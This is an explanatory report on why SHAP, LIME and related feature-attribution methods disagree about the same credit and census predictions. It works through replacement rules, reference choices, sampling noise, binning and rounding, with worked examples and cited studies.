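SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs for Pratama and Tseng's credit model, which combined five smaller models. The model had only 17 inputs, so two random top-ten lists would share about six on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time. For the order of the eight shared inputs, the researchers report a Kendall's tau of 0.43, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. SHAP and LIME therefore agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs, which isn't distinguishable from chance with so few inputs (p = 0.18).

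Even the 0.43 leaves out the most striking disagreement. LIME ranked whether the applicant owned a home as the most important input, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The researchers' comparison of eight inputs excluded it because it wasn't in SHAP's top ten. SHAP's top input, the size of the loan relative to income, ranked third in LIME.

These rankings are also averages over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so part of the difference may come from the applicants. Some may be random too, since *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME on unchanged inputs can alter its rankings. Pratama and Tseng also applied SHAP to each of the five smaller models. Those rankings had an average tau of 0.78, so changing the model altered them less than changing the method did. But four of the five were similar tree-based models, and rankings from less closely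 related models could differ more.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, found broader agreement between LIME and two versions of SHAP on random forests, which combine many decision trees. On the 20-input German Credit dataset, all three methods linked long loans and large amounts to bad credit risk, but they diverged on other inputs. According to LIME, having no checking account strongly lowered the predicted risk. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, also found that it lowered the risk, but KernelSHAP found almost no effect. The same split appeared for older applicants' age. TreeSHAP matched LIME better than it matched KernelSHAP, which is surprising because both versions of SHAP estimate Shapley values.

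On a second dataset, with 32 inputs describing clouds and weather, the three methods showed the same general patterns, differing mainly in how strong the patterns were. But Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye, from charts that average the scores of all cases with similar values of an input. Averaging can hide disagreements about individual cases, so their results don't contradict the lower agreement that Krishna and colleagues found when they compared explanations of individual predictions.

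### Do complex models and more inputs make it worse?

Model complexity seems to matter somewhat even when the inputs stay the same. On the COMPAS and German Credit data, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for a neural network than for a logistic regression. They suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, so each method gets it wrong in a different way. The German Credit results are weak evidence, though, because the logistic regression was right for only 65% of applicants and the network for 64%, while calling everyone a good risk would be right for about 70%.

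The drop in Blattner and colleagues' study was much larger, from 1.76 shared reasons to 0.74, but their complex models also had far more inputs, so the effect of complexity can't be separated from the effect of the extra inputs.

In tests by Krishna and colleagues, explanation methods did not consistently disagree more when models had more inputs. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, which has seven, but some of that drop occurs because the expected score for random rankings falls from 0.14 to 0.05. They then added two larger datasets and used rank correlation and pairwise agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of inputs. They saw no drastic change between seven inputs and 128, except that LIME and KernelSHAP agreed substantially less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

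An organisation that adds inputs to its model can therefore expect the explanation methods' lists of top reasons to differ more, even if their overall rankings remain about as similar as before. A refused applicant sees only four reasons, so similar overall rankings are of little help to them.

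## Why do explanation methods disagree about the same prediction?

Most explanation methods score an input by comparing the model's prediction with what the model would predict if that input were missing or different. Few models can run with an input missing, so methods replace it, and they do so in different ways. They also differ in how they divide credit among inputs that interact. These differences can produce large disagreements, even between tools that share the name SHAP.

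### The Shapley formula needs a rule for missing inputs

SHAP averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins them. With two inputs, the formula reduces to

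φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

In game theory, the problem specifies v. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day, so v(S) is the profit when only the employees in S turn up. A credit model has no equivalent, because it needs a value in every column to produce a score. Whoever applies the formula must therefore decide what v(S) means, and there are three common rules for doing so.

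| Rule | What replaces the absent inputs | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed reference values, such as zeros or averages | f(x_S, b) |
| Marginal | Values from background cases, whatever the known inputs are | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Conditional | Values from cases that match the known inputs | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

Here f is the model, x_S is the applicant's known values, b is the reference values, and E is an average over the data.

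The marginal and conditional rules can give different results for a very simple model. Suppose the output equals x1, and the data contain a second column, x2, that is an exact copy of x1. Both columns are 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. For a person with the values (1, 1), the two rules give:

| Rule | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
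| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two rules differ only in v(x2). Under the marginal rule, x1 takes a random value even when x2 is known to be 1, so the average output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional rule, x1 must also be 1 when x2 is 1.

Some of the confusion dates from the beginning of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional rule, but KernelSHAP fills in absent inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists the quantity each method is said to estimate separately from the one its algorithm approximates. For KernelSHAP, the stated quantity is conditional and the approximated one is marginal.

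### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". The marginal rule always gives a score of zero to an input the model never uses, which helps a developer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with inputs the model does use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. A developer who took that score literally would look for a fault in how the model uses body mass index.

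The same property can be useful to an auditor. If a bank deletes sex from its model but keeps occupation, the marginal score for sex is necessarily zero. An auditor who adds sex to the list of inputs and uses the conditional rule can get a nonzero score, which reveals that sex helps predict the model's decisions. But the auditor can't tell from that score whether the model uses sex directly or only something correlated with it. In the copied-column example, a model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would have the same conditional scores, 0.25 and 0.25.

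Marginal scores do differ between those two models, changing from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). Critics of the marginal rule see this as a weakness because the models make identical predictions for everyone in the data. Their predictions differ only for someone whose x1 and x2 have different values, and no such person exists. A defender could reply that the difference is real and would matter if the two columns ever held different values, for instance through a data-entry error.

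The criticism is stronger when the artificial cases are impossible. Suppose a credit model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. The marginal rule can replace an applicant's income while leaving the debt and the ratio unchanged, a combination that no applicant could have. The model's training data contains no such cases, but its output for them affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Slack and others built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

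A different problem with conditional scores is that they depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if an applicant has both a sufficient income and a clean repayment record. Half the applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. For an applicant who meets both, income and repayment record score 0.375 each. If the analyst adds a second copy of the repayment column, income scores 0.42 and each repayment column scores 0.17. The model's predictions haven't changed, but income is now clearly the top reason, and the two repayment columns together score less than the single column did before. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits could differ in this way if one included a perfect proxy for a protected attribute and the other didn't.

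Conditional scores are also much harder to compute. A model with 20 inputs has over a million possible sets of known inputs, and the conditional rule requires an average for each. Few cases in the data will match an applicant on many inputs, so analysts must estimate these averages with further models or assumptions. Two tools that follow the conditional rule can disagree because they estimate the averages differently, and usually nobody knows the true averages to check the estimates against.

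Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22" and doubt that Shapley values are suitable for most explanations. Chen and colleagues defend the marginal rule for finding out how a model works and the conditional rule for finding out what information its predictions reflect. Their position fits the copied-column example better, since each pair of scores correctly answers one of those questions. But readers need to know which rule a tool follows, because a zero could otherwise mean either that the model ignores an input or that the input is uninformative.

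The two rules give the same result when the inputs are statistically independent, because knowing one input then reveals nothing about the others. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. They also fitted a model to four inputs, one of which had no effect on the outcome. When the correlation between inputs was 0.9, revealing any single input, even the input that had no effect, changed the conditional prediction by the same large amount.

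### The reference can reverse a result

Even when two tools follow the same rule, they can compare an applicant with different people. For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the baseline and marginal rules both lead to a simple formula:

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight on input i and μᵢ is its average in the background data, or its reference value if there is only one reference case.

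Suppose a lender's score is f = x1 + 3·x2, where x1 is years in the current job and x2 is the change in the applicant's income over the past year, in thousands of dollars. An applicant with six years in the job whose income rose by $1,000 scores 9.

| Compared with | Score for job | Score for income change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both inputs | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| All applicants, who average (5, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
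| Approved applicants, who average (8, 0) | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Time in the job is the main point in the applicant's favour in the first row, a minor one in the second, and a point against the applicant in the third. All three rows are correct. The first explains why the score is 9 rather than 0, while the last explains why it is 9 rather than the 8 of a typical approved applicant. The gradient is the vector of weights, (1, 3). It matches the second row only because this applicant is exactly one unit above average on both inputs.

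The meaning of a zero reference depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining a prediction about a man from a model that treats men and women differently. His gender scores zero if the data represent men as 0 and −10 if they represent men as 1, although the two versions of the model make the same predictions. Using the average as the reference removes this discrepancy for a linear model, but nobody has the average gender value, and a more complex model may produce strange outputs for it.

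If a tool samples the background data, they can also vary by chance, but the reversal in the table doesn't depend on chance. It would remain no matter how many applicants the lender included in each group.

### How LIME produces its coefficients

LIME doesn't use the Shapley formula. For tabular data, the lime package works like this by default:

1. It divides each numerical input into four bands, each containing a quarter of the training data.
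2. It generates 5,000 artificial cases. For each input separately, it picks a band at random and then a value within that band.
3. It runs the original model on all of these cases.
4. It recodes each input as 1 if it falls in the same band as the applicant's value, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. It gives more weight to cases that share more bands with the applicant.
6. It fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, using the ones and zeros as inputs, and reports the coefficients.

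The weight in step 5 is exp(−k / 2w²), where k is the number of inputs outside the applicant's bands and w, the kernel width, is 0.75 × √d. This weighting is less local than the method's name suggests, because a case that differs from the applicant on every input still gets 41% of the weight of one that matches on all of them, however many inputs there are.

The coefficients describe bands, not exact values. If the model adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's coefficient is roughly its average contribution inside the applicant's band minus its average contribution outside it. Suppose a score rises by one point for every $1,000 of income, and average incomes in the four bands are $10,000, $20,000, $34,000 and $56,000. An applicant who earns $27,000 is near the bottom of the third band. LIME's coefficient for income is about

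34 − (10 + 20 + 56) / 3 = +5.3

The overall average income is $30,000, so the marginal SHAP score is 27 − 30 = −3. So LIME counts income in the applicant's favour and SHAP counts it against them, even though the model is linear in income and neither method has made an error. LIME's coefficient would be the same for everyone in the band.

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, interpret a LIME coefficient as the effect of a one-unit change in an input while the others stay the same. This is right if the user turns off LIME's grouping of numeric inputs into bands. With the default settings, the coefficient is the effect of being in the applicant's band rather than outside it. Salih and colleagues also warn that correlated inputs seldom change one at a time. This problem affects LIME more than marginal SHAP, because LIME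 draws every input separately, while marginal SHAP usually takes all the absent values from the same real person.

KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear model to ones and zeros, so the two methods look similar. In KernelSHAP, a 1 means that the input has the applicant's exact value and a 0 means that it is absent. The weight for a combination with s known inputs out of d is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

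where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs. With four inputs, the weights are:

| Inputs that match the applicant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Exact fit | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Exact fit |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

KernelSHAP's weighting formula divides by zero when all inputs are known and when none are, which amounts to giving those two cases infinite weight. Its linear model must therefore match the original model's output exactly in both cases, so the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. LIME has no such constraint, so its coefficients don't have to add up to any particular value.

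The difference matters when inputs interact. The model that requires both a sufficient income and a clean repayment record outputs 1 for an applicant who has both and 0 for a reference case that has neither. Shapley values give each input half the credit for this increase. If a user narrows LIME's kernel until almost all the weight is on cases with at most one change, each coefficient approaches 1, because failing either requirement is enough to lose the loan. The coefficients then add up to about 2, so they can't serve as shares of the result, though they are a good guide to what would happen if one input changed.

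### The two versions of TreeSHAP

The shap package has two algorithms for decision-tree models, both called TreeSHAP. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates exact values under the marginal rule for the background data the user supplies. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Its inventors meant this to approximate the conditional rule.

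The approximation depends on how the tree is built as well as on what it predicts. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either low or high. The model outputs 10 if both are low or both are high, and −5 otherwise. Of the 2,500 cases in the data, 500 are low on both inputs, 1,500 are high on both, and the two mixed combinations have 250 each. Two trees make these same predictions, but one splits on x1 first and the other on x2 first.

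For a case with two low values, the output is 10, which is 3 above the average of 7. The methods divide this difference as follows. The conditional row isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the same counts.

| Method | v(x1) | v(x2) | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x1 first | 5 | −0.5 | +4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x2 first | −0.5 | 5 | −1.25 | +4.25 |
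| Marginal, either tree | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Conditional, either tree | 5 | 5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The first tree splits on x1 at the top. When only x2 is known, the algorithm weights the two branches by their shares of the whole dataset, where 30% of cases have a low x1, and gets 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5. But two-thirds of the cases with a low x2 have a low x1, so the true conditional average is 5. When only x1 is known, the algorithm follows the low-x1 branch before it reaches the split on x2, so it uses the correct share. It thus treats x1 by the conditional rule and x2 by the marginal rule in the first tree, and does the reverse in the second. Here the marginal and conditional scores are the same, and path-dependent TreeSHAP matches neither. Liu and colleagues prove that more data wouldn't correct the error.

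*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents another pair of trees that compute the same function. Filom and colleagues chose the data so that both trees score almost equally well on the measures that training programs use to pick splits. A small change in the data could therefore lead to either tree, which answers the possible objection that a training program would produce only one tree of the earlier pair. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different input first for the two trees in at least 27% of cases. A US lender such as Discover, where Filom and colleagues worked, could base the reason it gives a refused applicant on the top input.

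Both pairs of trees are artificial, but the two versions can also differ on real data. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets and measured the importance of individual inputs and interactions, using the same approximation as path-dependent TreeSHAP. In 33 of the datasets, the approximate results for leading inputs or interactions differed by more than 30% from an exact calculation based on the marginal rule. These results are for components of SHAP scores, so they don't directly show how often the scores themselves would differ that much.

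A user can switch versions of TreeSHAP without noticing. The built-in SHAP functions in XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for building tree-based models, use the path-dependent version. The shap package also uses it for tree models when the user supplies no background data. If Kathirgamanathan and colleagues ran the path-dependent version, that may explain why they found that TreeSHAP agreed more closely with LIME than with KernelSHAP on the German Credit data.

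### Two attempts at a common framework

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explanation methods each fit a linear model to the original model over a set of altered versions of the case, called a neighbourhood. The methods differ in how they alter the case and in what the linear model has to match.

| Methods | How they alter the case | What the linear model matches |
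|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Add small random amounts to the inputs | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | Add small random amounts to the inputs | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Shrink all inputs towards zero together | Slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Set some inputs to zero | Outputs |

Explanation methods can disagree because they approximate the same function over different ranges. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2, which is the slope at that point. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1, which is the average slope between 0 and 1. The values differ because the function is curved, so no single straight line fits it both near x = 1 and across the whole interval.

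Han and colleagues formalise this as a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over the whole range of inputs. If the original model is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem does not imply any error. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds the second neighbourhood around it. That input may be nothing like the applicant, so a loan officer who cares only about similar applicants could still have a good explanation.

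In an experiment on a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy, the methods split into two groups, as the framework predicts. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input resembled one another. The split appeared even when the model was linear, because the first group recovers the model's weights and the second recovers each weight multiplied by the input's value. This matches what Krishna and colleagues found on the COMPAS data, where methods that measure slopes agreed with one another, as did methods that measure contributions. But Han and colleagues' version of LIME sets inputs to zero instead of using bands, so their LIME results may not apply to the lime package's default settings for tables.

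Fumagalli and colleagues classify methods by four choices instead.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What to explain | One prediction, or the model's behaviour overall |
| What to score | Single inputs, groups of inputs, or interactions between them |
| How to replace absent inputs | Baseline, marginal or conditional rule |
| How much of an interaction to count | None, a share, or all of it |

The last choice can change the sign of a score even if two methods agree on the other three. Suppose the model is

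f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

and the inputs are independent with averages of zero. For a case with the values (1, −2, 1), x1 contributes 1 by itself, the interaction of x1 and x2 contributes −2, and the interaction of all three contributes another −2. A method that ignores interactions gives x1 a score of 1. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so x1 gets 1 − 2/2 − 2/3 = −0.67. Occlusion removes x1 from the complete case, which removes both interactions too, and gives it −3.

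Fumagalli and colleagues found that two scores for the same word had opposite signs in a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative effect by itself. Its Shapley value was positive because "but" softened "bad" and reinforced "enjoyable".

This framework is more useful than Han and colleagues' for explaining why two SHAP tools disagree, because it separates the replacement rule from the treatment of interactions. It doesn't fully cover some gradient methods or LIME, which also depends on a measure of distance. Neither framework establishes which choices are right, but a user who can't reconcile two tools can at least check whether both are based on the same choices.

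### What attributions can't reveal

Explanations can also mislead when every method agrees. Suppose two models each take a single input x, where the first is f(x) = x and the second is g(x) = 3x − 2x². We want to explain their outputs at x = 1, with x = 0 as the reference. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at x = 1, so SHAP and integrated gradients give the input a score of 1 in both. But if an applicant sees that score and raises x to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 while the second's falls to 0.88.

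*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this problem. It proves that for some questions about how a model behaves near a case, such as whether raising an input would raise the output, conclusions drawn from the scores can be no better than random guesses. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

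The theorem also assumes that the model could be almost any function of a fairly flexible kind, including one that bends sharply near the case being explained. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people about the models that banks use. A user can also find out what a small increase in x would do by running the model again with a slightly larger x.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down which functions could have produced a prediction. The prediction alone is consistent with many functions. Common explanation methods are not informative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple, or that small changes in the inputs change its output only a little. In the example above, a user who knew that the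 model was a straight line could work out from the score of 1 that it was f and not g. The paper also informally conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple.

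## Does one explanation tool agree with itself when run again?

Two explanation methods can give different results because they follow different rules, but a single method can also give different results when run again. SHAP and LIME usually estimate their scores from random samples, so a lender that explains the same refusal twice, with the same model and settings, can get two different lists of reasons.

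### Where chance enters

KernelSHAP can make two kinds of random draw. The first is of background data, which it uses to fill in absent inputs. Each extra background case means more runs of the model, so a lender with 36,000 past applicants would rarely use them all and might draw 100. The second is of combinations of inputs to try. Eight inputs have 256 combinations, and the program can try them all, but 16 inputs have 65,536, so it usually tries a sample.

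For a simple model, the effect of the first draw is easy to calculate. Take again the score that rises by one point for every $1,000 of income, and the applicant who earns $27,000 when the average is $30,000. The SHAP score for income is −3, but the tool has to estimate the average from the background data. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, the average of 100 randomly chosen applicants is typically off by

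$20,000 / √100 = $2,000

so the SHAP score is −3, give or take 2. In about one run in fifteen it would be positive, and income would count in the applicant's favour. With 1,600 background cases the typical error falls to $500, and the sign would almost never change. But that takes sixteen times as much data to cut the error to a quarter.

In LIME, chance enters through the altered copies of the case, which are new in each run.

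Users may not know that a tool has drawn a sample. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a new message in version 0.52.0 for when the package uses only part of the background data, but Python hides messages of that priority by default.

### Five runs on an unchanged model

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations vary between runs. They use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that one prediction has several valid but substantially different explanations. They trained five types of model on four datasets. To test the explainer alone, they kept each model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times for each person in the test data, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. This gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per person.

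For one of the models, a neural network called FT-Transformer, they report how often the top-ranked input changed on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | People | Inputs | Pairs of runs with different top inputs | People whose top input changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

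On the two small datasets, the input with the largest average score kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers, it kept first place in only 70%. The top three inputs changed more often, differing in 28% of pairs of runs on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income, and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but the number of existing credits ranked second in one run of the explanation and eleventh in another, and no two of the five runs had the same top three inputs. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three inputs that each appeared in the top three in at least four runs. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit they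 varied at least as much for confident ones.

### Why a distance measure showed almost nothing

Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between two explanations, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores. With 100 background rows, almost no pairs exceeded the threshold for this distance on any dataset.

Suppose one run gives late payments a score of 0.031, debt 0.029 and income 0.012, and the next gives them 0.028, 0.032 and 0.013. The distance is

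√(0.003² + 0.003² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.004

which is tiny, but the top reason has changed from late payments to debt. When two inputs have nearly equal scores, a small random error is enough to swap them. The researchers think that such near-ties explain their results, although they didn't measure the gaps within individual explanations.

The result also depends on the threshold, which is the typical distance between two explanations that divide a total of 0.4 among the inputs partly at random. For ten inputs, the researchers' formula gives about 0.125, nearly thirty times the distance in the example. That may be too high for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, so most predicted risks, and therefore most scores, are probably small. The threshold for the top three inputs is much stricter, because replacing a single input exceeds it. Part of the contrast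 between 0% and 49% therefore comes from the thresholds. The 42.9% figure has no threshold, since it counts how often the top input changed.

A swap matters more to an applicant who is told only the main reason, because that reason changes between runs. An applicant who sees the scores can tell that late payments and debt matter about equally in both runs.

### A repeatable answer can still be the wrong one

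Summarising the background data instead of sampling it can make SHAP more repeatable. K-Means sorts the data into, say, 100 clusters, and SHAP uses a typical case from each. KernelSHAP weights each case by the size of its cluster. The clusters change little between runs, so the explanations hardly change either.

Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used all the training data. K-Means gave the most consistent explanations across runs, but they matched the full-data explanations least. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs in the K-Means explanations differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% for random sampling.

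This happens because the model's prediction for a cluster's typical case can differ from its predictions for people in the cluster. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the SHAP scores hardly change, because the clusters have nearly the same average as the full data. But a decision tree's predictions jump at cut-offs. Suppose a tree predicts a high risk for anyone with three or more late payments, and a cluster contains many people with none and a few with five. The typical case has one late payment and a low predicted risk, so the comparison leaves out the high-risk people.

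K-Means isn't inaccurate as a way to estimate the Shapley value measured against the 100 typical cases. But a lender that wants to compare an applicant with its real customers would get nearly the same misleading answer every time. Across all five types of model, the top three differed from the full-data result in 78 to 90% of comparisons. The figures for neural networks are less reliable because some of the sampled and full-data runs implied different model outputs for the same person.

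A newer method, Compress Then Explain, picks background rows that together resemble the full dataset. With this method, the top input on Give Me Some Credit still changed in 32.0% of pairs, down from 42.9%.

### Which random draws are responsible?

The researchers couldn't control the random seed that KernelSHAP uses to sample combinations of inputs, so they don't attribute all of the variation to the background data.

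This matters most for German Credit, because KernelSHAP could try at most 1,024 of its 65,536 input combinations. The other three datasets have eight or ten inputs, so KernelSHAP could cover every combination without sampling, and almost all of the variation there should come from the background data.

Tests with larger backgrounds support this. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training data removed almost all the changes. On German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks differed even with all the training data, presumably because KernelSHAP was still sampling combinations.

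Larger backgrounds take a lot of computing time. One run with a 100-row background took about 24 hours for the 9,000 borrowers on a single graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the background's size, 1,600 rows would take over two and a half minutes per borrower.

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) isolated the other source of chance in *QuadraSHAP*. They developed a way to compute nearly exact Shapley values for certain models and used it to check KernelSHAP on text classifiers. Both methods used the same 30 background texts, so sampling the background couldn't explain any difference. With 1,000 samples, KernelSHAP's largest error in a text was typically 10 to 43% of the text's largest score, depending on the dataset. Errors this large are less likely for a credit model with ten inputs, because it has far fewer possible combinations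 than a text.

Explanations can be unstable for models with many inputs, even when the dataset is small. Hwang and colleagues also tested 84 patients from a heart-rhythm dataset with 420 usable records and 278 inputs. The top input changed in 34 to 38% of pairs of runs, and the top three changed in about 80%.

### Is a change larger than the noise?

A change in how the data are prepared counts as having an effect only if it moves a tool's scores further than an ordinary rerun does.

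*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, from November 2026, applies this method to SHAP and LIME. The model is a random forest that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model stays fixed, but the experiment sorts ages into bins and replaces each age with the midpoint of its bin before the model receives it. The six versions use three, five or ten bins, which cover either equal ranges of ages or equal numbers of people. The table shows the typical change in the age score for 120 people, divided by the tool's noise floor.

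| Bins | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal ranges | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal ranges | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal ranges | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

All six SHAP changes exceeded the noise floor, but only two of the six LIME changes did. LIME's scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between reruns as SHAP's, after adjusting for their different units.

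A LIME ratio below 1 means that someone who compared two ordinary LIME runs, one before binning and one after, couldn't tell the effect of binning from chance. It doesn't rule out an effect, because the comparison before and after binning used the same random draws, while the noise floor compares runs with different draws.

SHAP's stronger response isn't necessarily a fault either. With three equal ranges, the model treats everyone up to 41 as if they were 29, so its input has changed. SHAP scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so they have to change when that gap does. LIME's linear model can absorb such a change in its constant term instead of in its scores.

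SHAP's noise floor may also be too low, because the reruns sampled new combinations of inputs but apparently kept the same 40 background rows. New background rows caused most of the variation on Give Me Some Credit, so redrawing them here would probably have made SHAP look less consistent.

Binning barely changed the overall rankings. The median rank correlation between explanations before and after binning was at least 0.979 for both tools, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. Two LIME runs on unchanged data had a median correlation of 0.944. On Give Me Some Credit, by contrast, rankings changed while scores hardly did. Both patterns are possible because a ranking changes only when one input's score overtakes another's, which depends on how close the scores are. The binning experiment covers only one dataset, one input and one type of model, so its ratios may not apply elsewhere.

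### How binning and encoding change the reasons

Rerunning a tool won't reveal the effect of binning, because the bins stay the same from run to run. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give an example from US census data. For one person, age was the most important input when SHAP used exact ages. When the researchers sorted ages into 12 bands and kept the same model, age fell to fifth place and its importance score dropped from 0.99 to 0.37.

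In a broader test, binning moved age by up to 20 places in some people's rankings. The dataset has only eight inputs, so these rankings must count each yes-or-no column that the researchers created for categories such as occupation. They also retrained the model for each set of bins, so some of the movement may reflect real differences between models.

Splitting a category into columns can also affect its rank. If a lending model favours white applicants, the credit race gets for a white applicant's approval may be split between "White: yes" and "Black: no". Both columns can then rank below an input that matters less than race as a whole. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by adding the columns for race together. But when they merged white and Black people into one category, the importance of race in predictions of public health coverage fell almost to zero.

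A company could exploit this to hide its model's use of a protected attribute. The researchers searched for age bands that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. With two bands on the income data, 89% of explanations still matched the model's original decision, so an auditor who checked the other 11% might notice a problem. With seven bands, about 95% matched. The paper describes the model as fixed in these experiments, but its mathematical definition has the model trained on the altered data.

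### Rounding errors in deep trees

TreeSHAP makes no random draws, so it returns the same scores every time, but rounding can make those scores wrong. Computers usually store decimal numbers to about 16 significant digits. The original TreeSHAP algorithm adds and subtracts intermediate terms that can become very large in deep trees. If two terms of around 10¹⁶ nearly cancel and leave an answer of about 1, the rounding error can be as large as the answer.

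Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, demonstrated rounding errors with an artificial tree in which only one input affects the output, so they knew the correct scores. At a depth of about 50, the errors were large enough to obscure those scores. They also found that different programs ranked the top ten inputs differently for a health model whose trees were only four levels deep. They attribute this to rounding too, but rounding errors have little chance to build up in such shallow trees, so some other difference between the programs may be responsible.

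Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, present an algorithm that avoids the large terms that cancel. It relies on the fact that a Shapley value equals an input's average effect when each other input is present with probability p, averaged again over all values of p from 0 to 1. The algorithm calculates the effect at eight fixed values of p and takes a weighted average. In their test, the original algorithm became unstable in trees deeper than 32 levels, while theirs remained accurate.

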